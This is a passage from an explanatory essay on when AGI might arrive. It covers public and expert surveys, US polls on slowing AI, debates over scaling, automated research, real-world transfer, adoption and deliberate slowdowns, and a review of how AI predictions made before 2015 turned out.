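The groups almost agreed about 2026, but their dates for the eight-hour mark were nine years apart. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so the public expected it to double in about eight months and then take more than seven years to double again. The experts' answers imply a similar but milder slowdown. People may have adjusted the current figure slightly for the first question, then answered the second without checking that the two answers were consistent. All three dates now look too late.

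Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) compares the panel's experts and public across 68 forecasts. On questions about what AI will be able to do, the two groups agreed in only 9% of cases. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. In the 2018 survey, by contrast, the public expected human-level AI decades before researchers did.

Researchers' forecasts have moved earlier since then, which explains some of the reversal. More concrete questions may also contribute, since it is easier to imagine "human-level AI" arriving soon than a machine finishing a full day of expert programming. But detail doesn't always make the public more cautious. In the panel's first wave, the average member of the public expected 26% of panelists to choose the rapid-progress scenario, slightly more than the experts' 23%.

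### Expecting AGI without wanting it soon

Many people who expect very capable AI would like companies to delay it. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 75% thought that somebody would develop expert-level AI, but 56% said that nobody ever should, or only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe. At least 31% must therefore hold both views. The survey's sponsor campaigns on this issue and published the results as the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), but pollsters without that interest also find that most Americans want AI to slow down. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collects five national polls from 2026:

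| Pollster and date | Respondents | View | Share who hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | The "use" of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | AI companies should slow down or stop development | 55% |
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | AI companies should slow down or stop "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% |
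| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | AI technology is developing too fast | 64% |
| The Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |

The CBS and Quinnipiac results differ by 22 points, although the interviews took place only about a week apart. Quinnipiac's question gave people a reason to slow down and implied that the delay would be temporary, while CBS asked only about speed. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% would stop development altogether, compared with 12% in CBS's. The five polls differ much less on the opposite view, with no more than 8% of respondents in any of them saying that AI was moving too slowly or should speed up.

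Support for a slowdown also stays fairly steady when researchers change the wording of the question. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development when the question included arguments for it, and 66% did when the question was written from the critics' point of view.

Party loyalty may be starting to affect the answers. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) reports that in late May 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By early October the figures were 82% and 59%, widening the gap from 5 points to 23. In between, President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown, and Democrats had used this against his party in the midterm campaign. The October figures cover registered voters, so a change in who was surveyed could explain some of the difference.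 However, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a 22-point gap in the AP-NORC poll, even though similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

None of the five polls included a question about when AGI will arrive, and people can think AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs or faked videos, without expecting AGI at all. They may also think so because the pace has surprised them. In March, a slight majority told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI was developing faster than they had expected.

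### Attitudes to enhancing people with AI

Most Americans also oppose combining people with AI, at least in the abstract. In the AIMS survey from the summer of 2023, 71% supported a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans" and 72% a ban on "robot-human hybrids". A separate sample that spring gave slightly lower figures, 66% and 68%. Most people (59%) opposed uploading human minds to computers.

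In the summer survey, 63% supported a ban on AGI that is smarter than humans, a smaller share than supported a ban on AI-enhanced humans. People who propose brain implants as a way to keep up with AGI may therefore find that the public worries more about the implants.

But the AIMS questions did not mention brain implants or define "AI-enhanced". The Sentience Institute presumes people had science fiction in mind, not hearing aids or artificial limbs that use AI. Someone who supports the ban might still welcome an implant that lets a paralyzed person speak. Supporters might also get an implant themselves if there were no ban and all their colleagues had one.

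People are more favorable when a pollster presents enhancement as a benefit. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 53% called "expanding human capabilities and consciousness" a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 23% called it a bad one. But it was the least popular of the six benefits listed, well below solving major scientific problems at 67%. Brain surgery, which was not part of the question, would probably put off some of the 53%.

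## Why do informed people still disagree by decades?

Some of the disagreement is about the definition of AGI. Chen's group thinks AGI already exists, and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, thinks it doesn't. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, settles on "proto-AGI". All three could give much the same account of what GPT-6 Astra can and can't do, but they differ over how much a system must do to count as AGI. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen's group argues that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. If two people expect AI to have the same abilities in 2030 but disagree about whether it will be AGI, they are disagreeing about the definition.

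Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organizations and look at the same data reach very different conclusions, even when they define AGI the same way.

Medians can make these differences look larger than they are. Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. But in the debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, Erdil put it at about 20%, and they agreed that this was not a huge difference.

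Such a gap can move a forecast by more than a decade. Suppose two people agree that without an intelligence explosion, AI has a 38% chance of surpassing experts by 2041. One of them gives an explosion before 2029 a 55% chance, so her median falls before 2029. The other gives it 20%, so his total doesn't reach 50% until 2041 (20% + 80% × 38% ≈ 50%). Their 35-point disagreement about one event puts their medians more than 12 years apart.

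### Can current methods reach AGI?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches, by training similar systems with more data and computing power, was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that more than 60% thought symbolic methods, which use explicit rules, would have a role in any system that approaches human reasoning.

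According to van der Weij, the AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies. Few of them can have seen unreleased models. Respondents could also skip whole topics, and only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a body, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

Respondents were asked whether one route would work, not when AGI would arrive. Someone who answered "very unlikely" might still expect researchers to find another route within ten years. According to the same report's chapter on embodied AI, there are so far "no intrinsic obstacles" to building agents with human-level performance in the physical world.

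François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, makes a clear argument against scaling. A person can be good at a task because they have practiced it or because they learn quickly, and only quick learning helps with a task that nobody has seen before. A model trained on most of the internet has practiced nearly everything, so its high scores are weak evidence of how well it learns. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that the focus on ever-larger models blurred the distinction between practice and learning ability. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), Chollet says that large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, "has plateaued on true generalization."

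Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that a system designed to produce text one piece at a time has no model of how the world works, no grounding in the senses and no real ability to plan. He wants AI to learn by observation and to predict what will happen in abstract terms rather than word by word. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

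Data may also run short. Sarma and colleagues cite one estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032.

People who expect current methods to suffice reply that scaling has improved models predictably over several orders of magnitude, and that nobody has given a principled reason why the improvement should stop at any particular size. Models can also learn from text that other models write. If a model still lacks something, such as memory or tool use, engineers can add it without starting over.

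The results of 2026 mostly support this side. In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Claude later helped cut it to 76,000 lines, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*. AI also proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, among other results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. These proofs are hard to explain as practiced skill, because there were no existing solutions to learn from.

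Models also improved quickly on Chollet's own test, ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026 and which people can solve completely. ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* gives early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The record then rose from 7.8% to 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and GPT-6 Astra raised it to 62.7% in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This result bears more directly than the score on Chollet's criticism that models learn inefficiently.

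Critics can argue that recent results partly support their views. Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. Marcus, who has argued for such symbolic models for nearly a decade, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Chollet could also be right that pretraining had stalled, since much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer.

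If so, the 76% may have answered the question correctly and still have little reason to expect AGI late. Short timelines can hold even if the methods of early 2025 aren't enough, but they require companies to keep finding the missing pieces as quickly as they have since then. This progress has weakened LeCun's objection less, because proving something about prime numbers doesn't show whether a system understands what happens when someone drops a glass.

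Models did badly on ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared and well six months later, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from developers adapting to that kind of puzzle. A very different test would provide good evidence if it were given to the models already available on the day it comes out. Chollet's side should expect AGI sooner if those models score close to people, while the other side should doubt that models have learned how to learn if the scores again start near zero.

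### Will automated AI research run away or stall?

If AI can do AI research, it might find whatever current methods lack. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research will soon see the kind of sudden progress seen in mathematics, where AI went from helping mathematicians to solving famous problems within months. Many results in AI research, as in mathematics, are easy to check. For example, researchers can test whether a new training method produces a better model for the same money. Patel expects automation to compress an enormous amount of progress into a single year.

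Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each one doubles the speed of research. The table compares a world where each improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the last with one where it takes 2.5 times as much.

| Step | 1.5 times the work | 2.5 times the work |
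|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 9 months | 15 months |
| 3 | 6.8 months | 18.8 months |
| 4 | 5.1 months | 23.4 months |

In the first scenario, any number of steps would fit into four years, at least until another constraint took effect. In the second, progress would slow down even though research speed doubled at every step.

Limited computing power can turn the first world into something like the second. Suppose a project takes five weeks of thinking and programming and five weeks of experiments on scarce chips. If AI doubles the speed of the thinking and programming, the project takes 7.5 weeks instead of 10, so research is only 1.33 times as fast. The second step, which requires 1.5 times as much work, then takes 13.5 months instead of 9. Even if the thinking and programming took no time, each project would take five weeks.

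Chips and power stations take time to build. In late 2025, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected the capacity of the world's largest data centers to grow about 17% a year, from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Computing power will grow faster than that, because chips are becoming more efficient and AI can take up more of each data center, but it can't double every few weeks.

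The reply is that researchers run many experiments they don't need. If AI also chose experiments well enough to halve the number needed, the ten-week project would take five weeks. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones, although some methods that work on a small model fail on a big one.

Another objection is that researchers must decide what to aim for. Patel (2026) discussed this in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* with three people who build AI: John Schulman of Thinking Machines, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten. According to 张's Chinese account of the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, all three found it credible that AI would make researchers ten times as productive within two years. But O'Neill distinguished research with a measurable target from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the target in advance. His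 example was the origin of GPT. DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games when Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. O'Neill attributed that choice to intuition rather than optimization, and said nobody knows whether AI can make one like it.

O'Neill's worry connects this dispute to the one about current methods. If AGI needs a new design and today's AI can't invent one, automated research could improve the old design very quickly and then get stuck. Sarma and colleagues describe a milder version, in which AI far beyond human ability arrives a decade or more after research is fully automated. That delay would affect what follows AGI more than when AGI arrives.

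METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which fits both views. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that AI would speed up research slightly, then modestly, and only then dramatically, so a modest speed-up should appear whether or not a dramatic one follows.

The share of research that AI does is also ambiguous evidence, since companies may need more automation just to keep the current pace as ideas become harder to find. A company's rate of progress, considered alongside its supply of chips, would be more informative. If AI did most of the research for a year and models improved no faster than they do now, people who expect an explosion should move their dates later. If the rate of progress doubled again while the supply of chips grew as usual, people who expect a bottleneck should move theirs earlier.

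### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over to messy work?

Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. According to 张, Millidge thinks this kind of training works better than expected because a single reliable signal of whether an answer is right isn't buried in noise. A proof checker can supply that signal in seconds, but a company may need a year to find out whether its marketing plan worked, and even then it may not know why.

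People who expect a long delay think that most work in the economy is like the marketing plan, where results are hard to check. Marcus predicted that Astra would have "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and do best where answers can be checked. Millidge similarly guessed that if there is no intelligence explosion by 2036, it might be because AI excels on every benchmark but never quite transfers from simulation to the real world.

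Models are also inconsistent. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes models that surpass people in advanced mathematics but sometimes fail at elementary problems, or answer a question perfectly in one wording but struggle with it in another. Visual perception also remains weak. Small failure rates matter a great deal in long jobs. If a job has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes the whole job without an error only 13% of the time, compared with 90% if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. People make mistakes too, but they often notice them, and so do models when they have something to check their work against.

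Models also don't learn a job the way an employee does. O'Neill said that some training methods cause a model to lose general abilities after a few hundred small updates, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but it also adds little new knowledge. Until someone solves this, a model used at a company for a hundred days may retain little about the job beyond the notes that fit in its working memory.

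Patel accepts this point despite his early dates. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what Patel describes. He says he has argued for a year and a half that missing learning abilities limit what models can do at work, and that it is naive to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar jobs. This view is compatible with his early dates if AI research is easy enough to check that it can be automated first, because automated researchers could then work on the learning problem.

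The case that AI skills transfer to new tasks is that some apparent limits of the models came from how people ran them. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture but did badly on the simple puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, which seemed to show that its skill didn't transfer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the model had been losing its earlier reasoning as it played. When it could keep that reasoning, and summarize it when it grew too long, its score tripled. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

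Those games are still much more clearly defined than office work. Each has a solution, a player quickly learns whether a level is complete, and nobody changes the goal halfway through. The result shows that better memory helps over a few hundred moves, which is weak evidence that it would help over a few months.

Erdil has made a prediction that would test part of this. He expects that in 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a store with a large, varied catalog, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both require good perception and steady performance over time. Success would not settle the disagreement, because games also provide a score. A better test would give a model an ordinary office job for six months and have managers judge the work without knowing who did it. If the model improved with experience about as much as a new employee does,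 the skeptics would lose their best argument.

### How quickly will capable AI spread?

Even if AI can do a job, employers may take decades to use it for that job. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". As Sarma and colleagues summarize it, factories and robots take time to build, regulators and courts move slowly, organizations have to rearrange their work before they benefit from a new tool, and workers and voters may resist. People who hold this view expect economic transformation in the 2040s or later.

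Other people think AI will be an exception because it can help with its own adoption. A sufficiently capable AI could learn how a company works, write the missing software and train the staff, whereas people had to redesign factories around electric motors. Competitors would also put pressure on any company that held back.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group forecast annual US economic growth of 2.5%, compared with the 2.0% typical of official and private medium-run forecasts. Respondents also gave forecasts for a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching their cost and reliability, and robots can help in any home or factory.

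Economists expected growth of 3.5% in that scenario by 2050. At that rate an economy doubles in about 20 years, compared with about 28 years at 2.5%. The economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55%. These are large changes, but the United States had similar growth in the years after the Second World War.

Economists reached these figures even though they gave, on average, a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run forecasts differ mainly because experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it will exist. For example, if two economists agree that rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, but one gives it a 20% chance and the other 50%, their forecasts differ by only 0.3 points. If both give it a 35% chance, but one expects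 it to add one point and the other eight, their forecasts differ by about 2.5 points.

The economists' answer is hard to reconcile with the scenario unless adoption is very slow. By 2050, companies would have had twenty years to use machines that do most work as well as people at no greater cost. Some economists make a serious case for explosive growth. Karger and colleagues cite a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI. They also cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, but his estimate covers realistic near-term adoption and isn't a forecast for AGI.

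Evidence of AI's economic effect is thin so far. Among Americans aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to others after generative AI spread. A Danish study found a similar fall but no link to the companies that had adopted the technology. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, but the trial is a reason not to judge AI's economic effect by how useful it feels.

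Slow adoption could only indirectly delay HLMI and other milestones that depend solely on what machines could do. AI companies need revenue or investors to pay for chips, and slow adoption could reduce both. Adoption is likely to be quick in AI research itself, because the companies that build the models can use them immediately.

Weak economic statistics can't settle this dispute yet, because both sides expect them at an early stage. An industry with few legal barriers, such as customer support, would be a clearer test. Suppose AI could reliably do nearly all of that work for less money. If most companies still employed about as many people three years later, even believers in early AGI should expect a slow transformation. If employment there had halved, the historical comparison with electricity would look much weaker.

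### Will anyone slow down on purpose?

Most forecasts describe what will happen if companies keep going as fast as they can. The AI Futures Project, for example, says its November dates apply only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. To get an overall probability from such a forecast, a reader also has to judge how likely a slowdown is, which is a question about politics. Suppose the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 60% without a slowdown and 25% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance is then (0.7 × 60%) + (0.3 × 25%), or 49.5%. Two people who agree about the technology could end up on different sides of 50% because one of them thinks treaties are more likely to slow development.

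Support for at least having the option to control the pace of AI development has grown inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Academics expressed similar views in the AAAI survey, with 77% prioritizing an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over the direct pursuit of AGI.

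Christiano wants to go further and pause progress on the algorithms behind the most advanced AI until security and alignment (making AI do what people intend) are ready for it. He puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if development continues at full speed, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The July statement also explains that a slowdown might not happen because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the technical and political tools to do it together. The statement did not commit its signatories to anything. President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, and an American one would achieve less if Chinese companies carried on. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it thinks it will need a global treaty. Inspectors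 can find a giant data center, but algorithms would be especially hard to police because a better training method may be a few pages of text.

The length of a slowdown affects the arrival date of AGI more than whether one occurs. A six-month pause moves a forecast by about six months, or less if companies keep researching and catch up afterwards. Only a lasting agreement could move an expected date from 2029 to the 2040s, and countries would have to keep to it while the potential rewards of breaking it grew.

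People who give little weight to a slowdown in AI development would have reason to reconsider if the United States and China agreed to let inspectors into each other's largest data centers, because governments rarely accept that kind of intrusion for show. If AI caused a serious disaster and no major country set a binding limit on development within a year, people who expect a slowdown would have reason to be less confident.

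## How did predictions made before 2015 turn out?

People have predicted human-level AI since the first computers, and many of the dates they gave have passed. The most famous predictions gave dates that were far too early. But people who thought computers would be unable to do a task for decades were sometimes just as wrong.

| Who and when | Prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | A computer passes for a person in at least 30% of five-minute tests | About 2000 | Clearly met by 2025 |
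| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Herbert Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Not yet |
| I. J. Good, 1962 | Machines design better machines, causing an explosion in science | 1978 | Not yet |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation (the 1990s) | Not by then |
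| Garry Kasparov, 1988 | No computer beats a chess grandmaster before 2000 | 2000 | One did later that year |
| Piet Hut, 1997 | Computers may need a century or more to beat people at Go | About 2097 | A computer beat a top professional in 2016 |

### Turing's fifty years

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and then says which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He thought that computers were already fast enough and would need only about a billion bits of storage, and that the hard part would be programming them. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people could fill that storage in fifty years.

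No program is known to have met Turing's standard by 2000. In 2014, contest organizers announced that Eugene Goostman, a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed by fooling a third of the judges, but many researchers rejected the claim. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) provides much better evidence, from 1,023 games. GPT-4.5 passed as human 73% of the time when told to play an introverted young person who used slang, and 36% of the time without that character, which was still enough to meet Turing's standard.

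Turing was therefore at most about 25 years too early, but his standard was low. Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and questioners chose it over the real person 23% of the time, seven points short of Turing's 30%. Longer conversations are harder for machines. Temtsin (2025) removed the time limit in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, and only one participant mistook GPT-4, an older model, for a person.

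Turing also expected machines to take much longer to pass a stricter test. In a 1952 BBC discussion, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. That means 2052 or later, which now looks more likely to be too late than too early.

### What the founders of AI expected

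Herbert Simon's most quoted prediction was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early predictions in his research for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, though writers often date it to 1965.

Simon's claim about what machines could do by 1980 was wrong. Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate what Simon meant, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. This only partly defends Simon, because comparative advantage is about which jobs it makes most sense to leave to people, and it can apply even when machines can do all of them. Simon did better on which work would stay human longest, naming jobs in rough, irregular surroundings and services that depend on meeting people face to face.

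Marvin Minsky made his 1967 prediction in a book on computation. An even bolder prediction, which *Life* magazine attributed to him in 1970, is much less reliably sourced. According to *Life*, Minsky said that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. The same article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that the robot Shakey could explore the moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that such a machine would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, so it is unclear what Minsky expected in 1970.

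The mathematician I. J. Good revised his dates. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 he was predicting that a machine far beyond any human intellect would arrive in about 1994, give or take ten years.

Famous quotations are a poor guide to what the whole field believed. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. A majority wrongly expected it by 2022, but almost three quarters thought it was more than 20 years away. Muehlhauser also found that most early AI publications gave no timeline.

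### Moravec's hardware and Japan's Fifth Generation

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his predictions on computing power. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that a humanlike computer would need ten trillion operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. His estimate was a hundredth of the figure Cotra later used for the brain in the biological anchors method.

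The hardware arrived earlier than Moravec predicted. Virginia Tech built a supercomputer of about that speed in 2003 for roughly $5 million, and graphics cards costing less than $1,000 are now faster. The hardware didn't produce humanlike intelligence, because nobody yet knew what program to run. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power may also have been too low, so the result doesn't show that computing power is irrelevant.

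Japan's Fifth Generation project was a plan rather than a forecast. The government announced it in 1981 as a ten-year effort to build intelligent computers, which planners hoped would reason, translate and hold conversations. When the project ended in 1992, engineers had built working parallel computers, but these fell far short of those hopes. Cheaper commercial machines had also caught up with the specialized hardware.

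The project alarmed other governments into spending more on AI. But Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. One such program configured computer orders and saved its owner an estimated $40 million a year. The boom is therefore weaker evidence about AGI forecasts than people often assume. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn that inflated expectations could lead to a collapse.

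### When the pessimists were wrong

In January 1988 Kasparov, then world chess champion, told a reporter there was no way a computer could beat a grandmaster before 2000. That November, the program Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen, and in 1997 its successor, Deep Blue, beat Kasparov himself.

Two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or longer to beat people at Go. He had good reason to doubt that Deep Blue's method of searching through huge numbers of positions would work for Go, because a Go player usually has about 250 legal moves to choose from, compared with about 35 in chess. But a better method came much sooner than he expected. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned which moves were worth searching by studying human games and playing against itself. It beat Lee Sedol,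 one of the world's best players, in 2016, as EDRM's *Shane Legg’s Vision* (2023) recounts.

Skeptics could be right about general intelligence but wrong about a particular task. Muehlhauser considers the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, largely correct and impressive in hindsight. But Dreyfus also scorned chess programs, and in 1967 he lost to one.

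### Why the early optimists were wrong

Many early researchers believed that chess required the core of human intelligence, so the principles behind a brilliant chess program would carry over to everything else. But a chess program doesn't have to see the board, understand a sentence or decide what matters, because the rules define every position and every legal move. Deep Blue eventually played chess better than any human, but it couldn't do anything else.

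A second mistake was to assume that a method that solved a small version of a problem would solve the full one. A planning program that can choose between ten actions at every step has 100 possible two-step plans to check, but ten billion ten-step plans. Because of this "combinatorial explosion", many programs that had worked in demonstrations failed on larger problems. Danny Hillis, who arrived at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1974, later recalled that the AI laboratory seemed to be in "explosive growth", but that within a few years "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that."

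The optimists also expected to learn fairly quickly how people think and turn that into written rules. But people turned out to be unable to state the rules they use to recognize a face or understand a joke. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that computers were good at long calculations but bad at pattern recognition and judgment, which might need a different type of machine in which no single component had an easily described job. Modern neural networks fit that description quite well, though they run on conventional chips.

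### Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions

A few famous predictions can't show how people usually go wrong, because writers quote the most embarrassing ones. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a larger collection in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year given a 50% chance.

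The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. The most common choice was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 34 of the 95 predictions (36%). One cynical explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove the forecaster wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala called the pattern "weak evidence" that experts prefer this range.

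One of the best-known findings of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction *relied on* expert authority. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and several others appeared in both groups because they sometimes cited expert judgment and sometimes gave another kind of argument. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data.

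Armstrong then compared the forecasters by field. AI Impacts (2015) had already calculated median dates for predictions made since 2000, using the first year in which each forecaster's statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
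| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

People working specifically on AGI were much more optimistic than other AI researchers. The samples are small, though, with only six futurists and six "others" since 2000. We also can't tell from the table who was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates have not arrived.

Armstrong and Sotala also found a worrying resemblance between 15 predictions that had already failed and the rest. Some of this resemblance was inevitable. A prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than 22 years away, so the failures could not include any long forecasts from recent decades. AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 put AI similarly far in the future, but this is less surprising because most of the predictions came from the same twenty-year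 period. The six earliest forecasts were unusually optimistic. All were shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

The collection is also a poor sample of opinion. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in AI Impacts' version came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. People who think AI is near are also more likely to make public predictions about it, as MIRI has acknowledged. AI Impacts compared these predictions with surveys of similar people who hadn't volunteered one, and found that the people surveyed gave dates roughly a decade later.

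### Do people predict AI just before their own deaths?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, proposed the "Maes–Garreau law" in 2007, naming it after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. According to this law, people tend to predict that a technology that could save them from death will arrive just in time. A 30-year-old would predict AI in about fifty years and a 60-year-old in about twenty.

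Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts tested the law by checking whether older people predicted shorter waits. If the law held, the correlation between age and predicted waiting time would be close to −1, but it was −0.017, or practically zero.

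This is good evidence against the law as Kelly stated it. It doesn't rule out wishful thinking, because someone who hopes to benefit from AI might prefer a date long before their death. But an early date alone isn't evidence that the forecaster fears death.

### Kurzweil's and Legg's dates

Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made their predictions around 2000, and both remain unresolved. Kurzweil, an inventor who also expects people to connect their brains to computers, argued in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that computing power would keep growing exponentially and make human-level machines possible by 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of his public bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the test by that year. The $20,000 stake will go to charity.

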